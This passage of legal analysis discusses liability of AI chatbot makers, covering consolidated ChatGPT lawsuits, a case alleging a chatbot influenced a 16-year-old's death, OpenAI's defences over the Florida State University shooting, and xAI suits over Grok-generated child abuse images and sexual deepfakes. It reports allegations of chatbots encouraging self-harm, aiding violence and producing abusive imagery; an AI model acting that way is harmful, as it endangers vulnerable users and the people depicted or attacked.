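Hart and Honoré's principle also applies less clearly here than it does to an adult attacker. A vulnerable 16-year-old's act may not have been fully free and informed, and the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot influenced it.

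The case is one of 12 that the San Francisco Superior Court has consolidated, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In a similar lawsuit against Character.AI, a judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. That decision let the family try to prove its case but did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death.

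OpenAI has relied more directly on foreseeability in lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer may be unable to predict a particular attack but still know that some users will seek help with violence. That general knowledge is enough to justify safeguards, but a duty to warn would require some sign in the conversation that a particular person was dangerous.

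The company also argued that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information for a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Whether ChatGPT is a product determines which legal rules apply, but not whether the conversations contributed to the shooting. After the plaintiffs amended their complaints, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

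Another developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, sued a user in July 2026, accusing a South Carolina man of using its chatbot Grok to generate sexual abuse images of children. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as the first such case and notes that xAI was also facing lawsuits that blamed the company for Grok's output. Konnath (2026), in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, reports that in one of those lawsuits, brought by women over sexual deepfakes of themselves, a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. That decision was procedural and did not settle who was at fault.

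xAI could still be at fault in the second case even if the first case succeeds against the user. A court can find both that a user deliberately produced illegal images and that the company failed to take reasonable precautions to prevent it.
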